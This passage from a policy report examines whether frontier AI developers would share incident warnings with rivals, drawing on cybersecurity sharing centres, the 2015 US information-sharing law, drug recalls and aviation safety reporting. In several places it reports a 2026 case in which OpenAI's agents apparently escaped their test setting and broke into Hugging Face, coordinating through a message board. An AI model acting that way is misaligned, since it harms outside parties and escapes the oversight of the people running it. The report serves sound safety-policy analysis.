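The Frontier Model Forum worries that broad reporting duties would make companies less willing to volunteer early warnings. A developer that might have told its rivals about a strange result could instead wait for its lawyers to work out whether the result was reportable. It might also file the minimum the law required and consider its obligations met. Voluntary channels can also be faster, and a 15-day deadline would not have sped up Irregular's warning to OpenAI.

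A duty to report would help most with incidents that a company has found but would rather keep quiet. If the law had required both Anthropic and Google to report their break-ins, Anthropic would not have put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing its own. A company also has less to gain by withholding the facts from rivals once a regulator has them.

The evidence so far does not show which effect is larger, because the existing duties have hardly applied to incidents like these. California's did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and the EU's led to a notice that apparently went no further. The July and August disclosures therefore show that companies sometimes share without a duty to do so, but not whether a stronger duty would have led them to share more or less.

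Protection from liability is probably more important than protection from antitrust law when the information concerns a company's own mistake. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, a lawsuit raised the company's exposure from 4 to 12, and the company would warn its rival only if the exposure was below 7. Suppose that antitrust law accounted for 4 of the 12 and possible damages claims for the other 8. An antitrust exemption alone would leave 8, so the company would still not warn its rival. A safe harbour that also removed a quarter of the liability would reduce the exposure to 6, and the company would give the warning. An exemption like the one Banks and Schiff propose would not reduce the risk of a suit like California's.

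Lawmakers could avoid some of the conflict by requiring developers to tell an authority promptly what happened and who may be at risk, but letting them explain the cause later. Rivals need early warnings even if some turn out to be wrong, and engineers will not send them if each one counts as a formal admission.

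## What do cybersecurity sharing centres show about rivals after an attack?

Competing American companies have warned each other about hackers for more than 25 years through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Since 2015 a federal law has given them much of the legal protection that some AI developers now want. Their record gives some idea of how rivals behave after one of them is attacked, and how much difference such a law makes.

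### How a warning reaches a competitor

An ISAC is usually a non-profit that companies in one industry pay to join, with larger companies paying more. Members agree to its confidentiality rules, and its analysts check the information members send in and pass it on. The United States has at least 28 of these centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*.

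Suppose an employee at a bank opens a fake invoice, and the bank's security team later finds the employee's computer sending data to an unfamiliar server. The server's address is an indicator, a technical trace that other companies can look for. The hash of the malicious file, a short code that identifies it, is another. The team sends both to the banks' ISAC and asks it to leave out the bank's name.

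An analyst at the ISAC first checks whether the address also hosts legitimate websites, because members that block such an address will cut off their own customers. The analyst then compares the address with other reports, labels it to show how widely it may be shared, and sends it to the members. Many members receive these warnings in a format their firewalls can read, so they can block the address within minutes.

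A competing bank then searches its old records and finds that one of its computers contacted the same server two days earlier. It removes the intruder and tells the ISAC, which now knows that somebody is attacking several banks.

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use around the world. Recipients may not pass red information to anyone else. They may share amber information with colleagues who need it and, unless the sender forbids it, with their organisation's clients. They may share green information within the wider security community but not publicly, and anyone may publish information marked clear. The protocol has no legal force of its own. Members follow it mainly because anyone caught ignoring a label could stop receiving useful warnings.

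A competitor doesn't learn which bank was breached, how much it lost or why its filters let the invoice through, so it can't use the warning to win customers. In terms of the earlier worked example, anonymity keeps S low, while q is high because criminals try the same trick on many banks. But after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, other AI developers most need to know why the safeguards failed, and an indicator leaves that out.

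### A bank centre, a retail centre and a car centre

The American financial sector opened its sharing centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999 without waiting for a disaster. A presidential directive on protecting privately owned infrastructure had encouraged industries to set up such centres in May 1998. American Banker's *Key cybersecurity law expires, leaving banks exposed* says FS-ISAC is widely regarded as the first centre for a single industry.

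Retailers still had no centre of this kind in December 2013, when the American chain Target announced that thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million payment cards. The thieves had entered Target's network using a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Two other retailers, Neiman Marcus and Michaels, disclosed card thefts within weeks, and Congress held hearings.

Target joined the banks' centre in March 2014. In May the Retail Industry Leaders Association opened a centre for retailers, with Target, Gap, Lowe's and Nike among the first members. The association said retailers faced persistent and increasingly sophisticated criminals. It had announced a broader cybersecurity programme in January, after the Target breach, so the breach very probably led to the centre.

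This is a fairly clear case of an attack on one company bringing its rivals together. Target joined too, although it had suffered most of the embarrassment. But Target was the victim of a theft, and the other retailers wanted to know about the thieves. They learned about Target's own mistakes from other sources. In March 2014 the staff of a US Senate committee reported that Target appeared to have missed several automatic warnings from its security software.

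The next large theft was from Home Depot, a chain of hardware shops, which lost the details of about 56 million cards between April and September 2014. The thieves had also got in with a supplier's login. The new centre did not prevent this theft, but it opened after the attack had begun, so this is a weak test of it. Still, it had been public knowledge for months that controlling suppliers' logins was important.

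The car industry already had plans for its centre, Auto-ISAC, before the shock that appears to have prompted it. On 21 July 2015, Wired magazine described how two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a moving Jeep over the internet. Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days later, and the industry formally set up the centre in August.

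However, the two main carmakers' associations had announced in July 2014 that they were working on a centre to prepare for attacks on cars that were increasingly connected to the internet. The demonstration may have sped up their work or persuaded reluctant companies to join, but they already had the idea. Similarly, AI developers did not get the idea of a standards body from the Hugging Face break-in.

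The Jeep's weakness was in a radio and navigation unit from Harman, a supplier that sold similar units to other carmakers. Rivals that used them therefore had good reason to ask whether their own cars were vulnerable. The US road safety regulator investigated and concluded early in 2016 that the other carmakers' vehicles did not have the flaw. Auto-ISAC was just starting work, so the case doesn't show whether its members would have settled the question among themselves.

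### Who sends and who only receives

ISACs publish little about how much each member contributes. The best public figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the US government started in 2016. It passes indicators directly between the computers of government agencies, companies and ISACs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it for about $1 million a month.

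In mid-2018, press reports said that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving these indicators and six were contributing any. This is close to what the free-riding models predict. Some of this imbalance may be harmless. A former FBI official told Bloomberg Government that small hospitals and companies benefit most from sharing because they cannot afford every security tool. They may have little to offer in return, and a large bank loses nothing by protecting them. A frontier AI developer that only received information would be more of a problem, since it has the staff and the models to find flaws it could share.

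In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that participants in CISA's automated threat-sharing service fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. The Record reports that the inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A year later, DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) updated these figures. The indicators in the table include suggested defences.

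| Year | Indicators shared | Participants outside the federal government | Federal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 | 52 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 | 21 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 | 18 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 | 17 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 | 18 |

More than half the participants left in 2021, but the volume of indicators fell by only 18 percent. In 2022 the number of participants fell by a tenth and the volume fell by 92 percent. According to the follow-up audit, this was because a single federal agency stopped sharing after having supplied about 9 million indicators.

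The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. A cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, making up 89 percent of one and 83 percent of the other. Without it, the year's total would have been at most a little over 2 million.

The 93 percent drop is therefore almost no evidence that companies had become less willing to help their rivals. The departure of 165 outside participants between 2020 and 2024 is a better sign of declining interest, although some may have moved to an ISAC or a commercial service. A published total for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange could be misread in the same way.

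The volume also doesn't show how useful the indicators were. The auditors asked 135 participants for their opinion, and ten replied, all private organisations. Those ten found the service useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably the least likely to reply.

### The 2015 Act

Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, recalls that before 2015, groups that wanted to share threat information often spent months, and occasionally years, arguing about antitrust agreements and privacy rules (Friedman, 2025, *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*). The Frontier Model Forum's members needed about a year to settle similar questions.

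The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was meant to shorten such arguments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies may share threat indicators and defences with each other and with the government without breaking antitrust law. Nobody can sue them for sharing as the Act prescribes, and what they tell the government is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. In return, they must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

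Two further provisions address concerns that AI developers' lawyers are likely to have. Sharing an indicator with the government does not waive a company's legal privilege over the information. The Act also creates no duty to act on a warning, so accepting one carries less risk.

The Act protects only the sharing of information. Customers can still sue a bank whose carelessness let thieves steal their savings. A company that admits its own mistake to a rival gets little protection from the Act, because the mistake is neither an indicator nor a defence. The Act would not have protected OpenAI from California's lawsuit.

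The Act does not mention AI, so it is also unclear how much of an AI incident it covers. The server addresses that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face would probably count as indicators, because they would help another company spot the same intruders, but an explanation of why the agents attacked probably would not. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that one could stretch the present definitions to cover much of what AI requires, but that he would "absolutely" like Congress to add distillation attacks and similar threats.

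### What happened when the Act lapsed

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which expired on 30 September 2025. It restored the Act on 12 November, let it lapse again briefly at the end of January 2026, and has since kept it in force with short extensions. The latest runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal of the information sharing law only with new limits on officials' contacts with social media companies. The obstacle is this condition, rather than opposition to information sharing. The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate's does not. On 1 November, 35 business groups urged the negotiators to adopt the House's text, arguing that AI systems now exploit flaws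 so fast that defenders need legal certainty (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

The lapses could have tested whether legal protection is what makes rivals share. If it is, sharing should have fallen sharply in October 2025 and recovered in November. Nobody appears to have published counts that would show whether this happened, so the evidence is limited to what people in the industry noticed.

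FS-ISAC said on the day after the expiry that it did not expect sharing among its members to change, because they had been sharing since 1999. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's centre, had promised much the same in *A Looming Deadline* (Weiss, 2025). Daniel said a year later that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have put off organisations thinking of joining an exchange or doing more.

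Sharing with the government seems to have suffered more. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports that Health-ISAC saw companies become less willing to share with federal agencies, and saw the agencies send less information back. An official at a software industry group said companies involved lawyers more often before sharing. Overall, CNAS concludes that sharing slowed but did not collapse.

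Even this may overstate the Act's importance, because the government shut down the day after the Act expired, so federal agencies would have sent out less information anyway. Daniel blames lower staffing and funding for the drop in CISA's alerts over the following year.

The people quoted also had reasons to slant their accounts. An ISAC would have alarmed its members by admitting that they had stopped sharing information, while trade associations lobbying for renewal had reason to describe serious damage. But the ISACs also supported renewal, so reporting that little had changed went against their interest in winning it. That makes their reports somewhat more believable.

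If they are right, companies that already have contracts, habits and personal contacts for sharing can keep exchanging indicators without a special law. The law probably matters more to companies new to sharing, which have to persuade their lawyers first. Most AI developers are in this second group. By the end of 2026, the Forum's six members had been exchanging information formally for less than two years, and developers outside the Forum may have no formal exchange at all.

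### When the danger comes from a member

ISAC members have a common enemy outside the group, such as the criminals behind the fake invoice in the earlier bank example. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the intruder belonged to OpenAI, which would have had to report on itself. The distillation exchange is much more like an ISAC than anything that followed the break-in.

Public accounts of ISACs include few cases in which a member caused the harm, partly because members' exchanges through ISACs are confidential. The banking and security software industries offer better examples, though in both the important exchanges took place outside the ISACs.

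In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank stole $81 million by sending false payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network that banks own jointly. SWIFT's own systems had not failed, but a bank with poor security can endanger others on the network because they act on the messages it sends.

Thieves had used a similar method a year earlier to take about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador. The bank sued Wells Fargo, the American bank that had carried out the thieves' transfer orders. Neither bank told SWIFT, which learned of the theft only when Reuters asked about it in May 2016. To report it, both banks would have had to discuss their own conduct during a lawsuit. Other banks therefore received no warning, which might have led Bangladesh's central bank to check its defences.

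SWIFT then reminded its customers that they had to report such thefts, set up a service for sharing indicators, and published a list of compulsory security measures. From the end of 2017, each bank had to state whether it complied, and other banks could ask to see the answer before doing business with it. At first banks could assess themselves, which was also a weakness of Responsible Care, but SWIFT later required an independent assessment. A bank that other banks don't trust cannot easily move money abroad, so SWIFT had leverage over its customers that the chemical industry's association lacked over its members.

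The security company CrowdStrike was at fault in July 2024 when its software update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made the program look for a twenty-first piece of data when it had received only twenty. CrowdStrike's competitors could gain customers but also lose trust, because their software had the same deep access to Windows.

They acted on both motives. CrowdStrike's president complained that rivals were trying to frighten its customers by exploiting the failure. Yet in September, Microsoft brought CrowdStrike together with competitors including SentinelOne, Sophos and Trend Micro to discuss safer ways to release updates. Microsoft later required security companies in its partner programme to send out updates gradually and watch for problems, so that they could stop a faulty one before it reached every computer.

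CrowdStrike had also published a detailed technical explanation within three weeks, although Delta Air Lines had already said it would seek damages. As with OpenAI in 2026, everybody knew who was responsible, so staying silent could not have protected the company. The explanation gave its rivals what they needed to check their own products, and Microsoft had enough power over all of them to require them to apply the lesson.

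In both cases, the rivals depended on a company or network that set the rules afterwards. AI developers have no obvious equivalent. Irregular could refuse to run a careless developer's tests, but the developer could run them itself. A cloud company that rents computers to a developer often competes with it.

An ISAC could still have helped in July 2026. If Hugging Face had sent the server name and the outside account it had found to a centre that OpenAI also belonged to, OpenAI might have recognised its own server days before the two companies compared their findings. Anonymous submission would have made reporting easier for a victim that did not want publicity. The centre would have found it much harder to get OpenAI to describe its agents' message board.

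### The plan for an AI centre

In July 2025, a year before the break-ins, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director, to promote sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence".

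This wording suggests an ordinary ISAC, through which companies would hear about people attacking or misusing AI systems. Such a centre is a poor fit for an accident like OpenAI's, for the same reason that the threats category in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is.

The government already had a simpler arrangement, a playbook that CISA (2025) had published in January 2025. It explained how the agency's partners could voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what the agency would do with the reports. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomed the plan's support for sharing but argued for using existing centres rather than creating a new one. As the information technology sector's own centre, IT-ISAC stands to benefit from that approach, though a separate centre would have to build trust among its members from nothing.

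Progress on the AI information-sharing centre was slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

Other bodies have taken over parts of its job. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack, the White House said it would bring AI developers together with companies that run essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The announcement came too early to be a response to OpenAI's admission. By October the administration also had an AI security task force, but CISA, the agency with the most experience of running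 such exchanges, had no visible part in it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

The proposal that most plausibly responds to the break-ins came from industry. On 6 August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats involving AI agents. The exchange could reach Hugging Face and xAI, which the Frontier Model Forum's channel does not cover.

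A government-backed centre might also give companies less legal protection than they are used to. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council, ANCHOR-CI, to replace one in which executives could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new council's founding document omits those protections. If an AI centre had the same terms, the 2015 Act would protect a developer that shared a server address, for as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, but the developer would not be protected when explaining how its own agents escaped.

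## What do drug companies do when a competitor's product causes harm?

When a medicine harms patients, the company that sold it usually bears the most responsibility. A harmful medicine is therefore a closer comparison for a runaway AI model than a bank break-in, which is committed by an outsider. Drug companies seldom warn each other directly. They learn about each other's failures from public announcements and from regulators, which can require every manufacturer to check for the same fault.

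### Do rivals gain or lose?

Shortly before the US Congress tightened drug law in 1962, several medicines proved dangerous. The best known was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) found that the bad news lowered the share prices of the companies responsible and of the industry as a whole. Sales of other drugs did not fall, which suggests that patients had not lost faith in medicines generally. Share prices also held up for European drug makers that did little business in the United States. Dranove and Olsen concluded that share prices fell because investors expected expensive new testing rules.

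The contagion effect, in which one company's failure costs its rivals money, came from stricter rules passed by Congress, not from customers' reactions. In the recalls of the 1970s and 1980s, only the recalling company's shares fell. By then those rules were in place, and another harmful drug was less likely to lead to further regulation.

Other research on share prices has had mixed results. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002) studied withdrawals from 1966 to 1998 and found that direct competitors' shares had risen significantly five days after the announcement, according to *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2005). This is a competitive effect, in which rivals gain from customers leaving the company that failed. But Cawley and Rizzo also cite an older study of withdrawals from 1974 to 1982, in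 which rivals' shares lost an average of 1 percent over the two weeks around the bad news. Because studies of different periods and samples have found a gain, a loss and no effect, it would be unwise to assume that a drug company normally profits when a competitor's product hurts people.

Cawley and Rizzo studied patients instead of investors. They used a national survey to examine what happened after manufacturers withdrew seven drugs between 1997 and 2001. The drugs came from six classes (groups of drugs that treat a condition in a similar way). People generally used the remaining drugs in a class more after a withdrawal, but in some classes more patients stopped taking the remaining drugs too.

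Zhang (2006), in *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*, found similarly mixed effects on competitors after the two largest drug withdrawals between 1996 and 2003, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. Competing brands sold more, but their marketing became less effective. Doctors needed a substitute to prescribe, but may also have become harder to persuade that it was safe.

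### Vioxx and the drugs that resembled it

On 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis drug with yearly sales of $2.5 billion. A trial of 2,600 patients had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of use. Merck's shares fell nearly 27 percent that day, erasing $25 billion of the company's value, according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004).

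Pfizer sold two drugs similar to Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra. Its shares rose 42 cents, or about 1.4 percent, to $30.60, according to a press report republished by the law firm Kline & Specter (2024). Analysts disagreed about whether Pfizer would gain Merck's patients or suffer along with Merck. One told CNN/Money that the problem was specific to Vioxx. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the same day that it would watch the whole class of drugs.

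Pfizer's advantage lasted about two weeks. On 15 October it announced that Bextra might raise the risk of heart attacks in bypass surgery patients, and its shares were down 4.5 percent that afternoon (CNN/Money, 2004). On 17 December it said that Celebrex had more than doubled the risk of heart attack in a large cancer-prevention trial. Its shares fell 11.1 percent, the NZ Herald reported. *A Second Look at an Entire Class of Pain Relievers* (Hathaway, 2004) reported that scientists were divided over whether the whole class was dangerous or only high doses of Celebrex.

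In the earlier worked example, q is the probability that a rival's product has the same flaw. On the day of the withdrawal, investors apparently thought q was low, and they were wrong. Most of Pfizer's later losses came from evidence about its own drugs, not just from their similarity to Merck's. The withdrawal seems to have helped produce that evidence, because the organisers of the Celebrex trial brought in independent heart specialists to re-examine its data after Merck's announcement. Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's admission in July 2026 for much the same reason.

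In April 2005 the FDA forced Bextra off the market, citing a rare skin reaction, and required many other painkillers to carry warnings like the one on Celebrex. An analyst quoted by the New York Times (2005) thought this could help Celebrex by reducing the stigma attached to it. When a rule covers every product in a class, each company has less to gain from claiming that only its competitor's product is dangerous.

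### Do rivals learn from a failure?

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) examined what companies do with their own drugs when a competitor's drug fails in testing. The study covered 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared projects whose competitors had recently failed with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose competitors had not.

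In an average quarter, companies abandoned 1.2 percent of the projects still running. The rate more than doubled in the six months after the failure of a rival drug that treated the same disease in the same way. It rose by 18 percent if the failed drug worked in the same way but treated another disease. If the failed drug treated the same disease in a different way, the rate did not change on average, but companies were more likely to continue where there were few competitors.

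Drug companies sometimes stop their own trials after a competitor's similar drug fails. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed in a trial. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO drug.

Krieger found no rise in abandoned projects in the nine months before a competitor's announcement. This suggests that companies were reacting to the news, rather than that their drugs failed at about the same time because they shared a bad idea. Krieger roughly estimates that learning from competitors redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

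Medical device makers react in almost the opposite way. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, matched FDA recall records from 2003 to 2015 with 16,456 applications to sell devices similar to existing ones. A company submitted such an application every 160 days on average. When its competitors' recalls over the previous two years were one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, its next application came about 42 days sooner. A similar rise in the company's own recalls delayed it by 75 days.

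After several patients died in 2005, Guidant recalled some of its best-selling implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm. It did not submit another new model for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new ones in quick succession.

Competitors' recalls sped up applications on average, but when the recalled product was of exactly the same type, the next application came about 13 days later than it otherwise would have. Companies may take more care when the fault is in a product like their own. A later version of the study, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, found a smaller speed-up of a little over two weeks, and only among publicly traded companies and those with a broad range of products. The speed of applications after a recall did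 not predict the quality of later products. The researchers concluded that companies were responding strategically to a market opportunity.

The difference probably lies in what a failure reveals. A failed trial suggests that an untested idea is wrong. Doctors have used defibrillators for decades, so a faulty one suggests that one company built it badly. AI developers have to judge which kind of failure a rival has had. If they think the rival's agents escaped because of how everyone trains agents, they have reason to slow down and check their own. If they blame the rival's carelessness, they have reason to release a product while the rival's customers are unhappy.

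None of this required companies to cooperate. NewLink could read Incyte's announcement without speaking to Incyte, and Medtronic could find Guidant's recall in a public database. American law requires companies to register most clinical trials, tell investors about important failures and report recalls to the FDA. But an announcement often leaves out the cause, and Krieger points out that scientific papers with the detailed results may take years to appear or never appear.

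### Contaminated heparin and shared audits

Drug companies started to cooperate after a failure by suppliers. In January 2008, children on dialysis at a hospital in St. Louis had sudden allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. The heparin came from Baxter, which supplied about half the American market and soon began a recall. In March, scientists identified a contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a much cheaper substance that the standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. Somebody in China had probably added it deliberately. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, but it could not establish how many the contaminant had caused.

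Baxter had bought the ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, an American company with a plant in Changzhou. The FDA had never inspected that plant because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. B. Braun, which used the same supplier, recalled its heparin too. Baxter's main American competitor, APP Pharmaceuticals, had clean heparin from other sources and increased production to fill the gap. Whether a rival gained or lost therefore depended largely on where it bought its ingredients.

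In 2009, drug makers and suppliers founded a consortium called Rx-360 to make their supply chains safer. The heparin scandal was the most prominent of several that prompted it. Others involved melamine, an industrial chemical that producers in China had added to milk and pet food to make them appear richer in protein.

The consortium's main tool is the shared audit. A drug maker has to check its suppliers, and a large supplier may receive dozens of inspection teams a year, all asking similar questions. In a joint audit, several customers agree on what to examine and split the cost of one inspection by an outside auditor. The supplier can correct mistakes in the report and protect its trade secrets before the customers see it. Other companies can pay for access later. A drug maker that has inspected a supplier on its own can also share its report if the supplier consents.

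Suppliers accept shared audits because they get fewer visits. Each customer still decides for itself whether to buy, since regulators hold it responsible for its ingredients. Deciding separately also reduces the antitrust risk, because the companies share facts about a supplier without agreeing to boycott it. Charging for reports limits free-riding, since only companies that pay receive them.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether shared audits have made medicines safer. An auditor who visits for a few days may miss deliberate fraud, particularly further up the supply chain. If one auditor misses a problem, all the customers that rely on the report miss it too.

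Rx-360 members also need to reveal little about their own failures, because the audits cover other companies' factories. The AI developers' exchange on distillation is similar in that respect. But AI developers could copy Rx-360's joint audits quite easily. Four of them used the same testing contractor in 2026, and a single joint audit could have checked whether the contractor's test environments were connected to the internet.

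### A probable carcinogen in blood-pressure pills

In the summer of 2018, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai reported finding NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in its valsartan. Many companies around the world bought this ingredient for their blood-pressure pills. NDMA, one of a group of chemicals called nitrosamines, had formed as a by-product after Huahai changed its production process in 2012. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of contaminated valsartan every day for four years, it might cause one extra case of cancer.

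Recalls followed in more than twenty countries. Regulators then looked for the same problem at other manufacturers. Manufacturers have to file confidential descriptions of how they make each ingredient, so officials could check for similar chemistry at companies that had never seen Huahai's process. They also tested related drugs and published their test methods. Within months, nitrosamines had turned up in ingredients from other manufacturers, including Hetero and Aurobindo in India.

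In September 2019 the European Medicines Agency told companies to review all their medicines with chemically synthesised ingredients for nitrosamines, even if no one suspected a problem. The FDA asked for similar reviews a year later. Companies with no connection to valsartan therefore had to look for a fault that a competitor's supplier had discovered.

The regulators had access to information about Huahai's new process but missed the danger for about six years. A private laboratory, Valisure, raised the alarm about NDMA in the heartburn drug ranitidine in 2019. The FDA measured much lower amounts than Valisure had, but found that the level rose in storage, and in 2020 it had the drug taken off the American market.

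The duty to check also led companies to share some data voluntarily. Nitrosamines can form when a drug reacts with traces of nitrite in fillers and other inactive ingredients, which many companies buy from the same suppliers. Companies pooled their nitrite measurements through Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that conceals which company supplied each result. They all needed the data to satisfy the regulator and had little to gain by keeping their own measurements secret.

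### What a regulator can pass on

American drug companies must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. California gives AI developers the same time to report a critical safety incident, but the drug rule has a far lower threshold. A single patient's reaction can trigger it, even if nobody knows whether the drug was responsible. The rules also let a company file the report while denying that its drug caused the harm, although lawyers can still use the facts against it.

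The FDA receives reports about every drug in a class, so it may notice a pattern that a company with only three reports of harm might attribute to chance. It can then require all the manufacturers to add a warning, whether or not they trust each other. This makes voluntary exchange less important, because companies can learn of a danger even if a competitor is reluctant to share what it knows. Voluntary exchange is still useful when the regulator has poor information, as the FDA did about heparin suppliers in China.

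Even in this heavily regulated industry, the FDA does not always share or act on safety information. It must protect trade secrets, so it may know why one company's unpublished trial failed and be unable to tell another company that is planning a similar one. It can also fail to act on public information. The FDA clears many medical devices because they resemble an older device. RAPS (2023), a regulatory affairs publication, described a study of 156 devices cleared this way that later underwent the most serious class of recall. For roughly 44 percent of them, the older device had also undergone a recall of that class.

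AI has only parts of this system. METR has had inside access to several frontier developers, but only with their permission, and it cannot require one developer to fix a problem it found at another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. The European Union comes closest, since developers must report serious incidents to it and it can demand information from them. But even the EU has not publicly ordered developers to search for a fault found at a competitor, which drug makers had to do for nitrosamines.

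After OpenAI's admission in July 2026, a regulator with the FDA's powers could have told every frontier developer to search its test records by a set date and report the results. Anthropic did this voluntarily. The regulator would also have needed to know what to ask for. Drug officials could search filed descriptions of manufacturing processes for the chemistry that produces NDMA, but AI developers file no comparable account of how they train and test their models. There is also no published test that reliably shows whether a model will attack outsiders.

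Speed would be another difficulty for an AI regulator. The European order to check all chemically synthesised medicines came more than a year after Huahai's discovery, and companies then had many months to comply. Valsartan was still the same molecule by then, but a frontier developer would probably have replaced the model in question more than once. The regulator would therefore have to pass on warnings within days, before anyone fully understood the cause.

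## What do aircraft makers do when a competitor's aircraft fails?

Airlines and aircraft makers, like drug companies, learn about each other's failures mostly through public bodies. Part of the US system began after a crash that another airline's warning might have prevented.

### A warning that did not reach TWA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud when a controller from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, cleared it for the approach. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, the minimum shown on one part of their chart. The captain noticed that another part gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area they were in, but the crew decided the clearance overrode it. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing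 727-231*.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same place. They were flying in good weather and saw the mountain in time, according to *Early Warning*, a history of confidential reporting. They reported the mistake through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots and notified the FAA. But the warning did not reach other airlines. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) explains that the industry had no accepted way to get such a warning to everyone who needed it.

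Competition doesn't explain this very well. United had already told the regulator, and it had nothing obvious to gain from a TWA crew making the same mistake. Its warning also got further than Bert Dunn's, which didn't leave Babcock & Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, listed the FAA's inaction as a contributing cause, because the agency had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood the phrase differently. Flight 514 might have been saved if United had called TWA, or if the FAA had acted on what it knew.

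### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975 and then asked NASA to run it. Pilots had good reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences, a power NASA doesn't have. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA funds it and grants immunity, and NASA collects and analyses the reports.

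Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, descends too early and notices in time. The pilot describes this on a form with a detachable strip for a name and telephone number. NASA's analysts call if they need more detail, then date-stamp the strip, return it and keep no record of the name. They remove the airline's name and other identifying details before adding the report to a database anyone can search. If the hazard is urgent, they send an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

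The stamped strip protects the pilot if the FAA finds out about the mistake in some other way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who filed the report within ten days. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

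In its first three months, the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 1996, NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality. The number of reports per year had grown from roughly 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). That growth shows that pilots trusted the system, but it doesn't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

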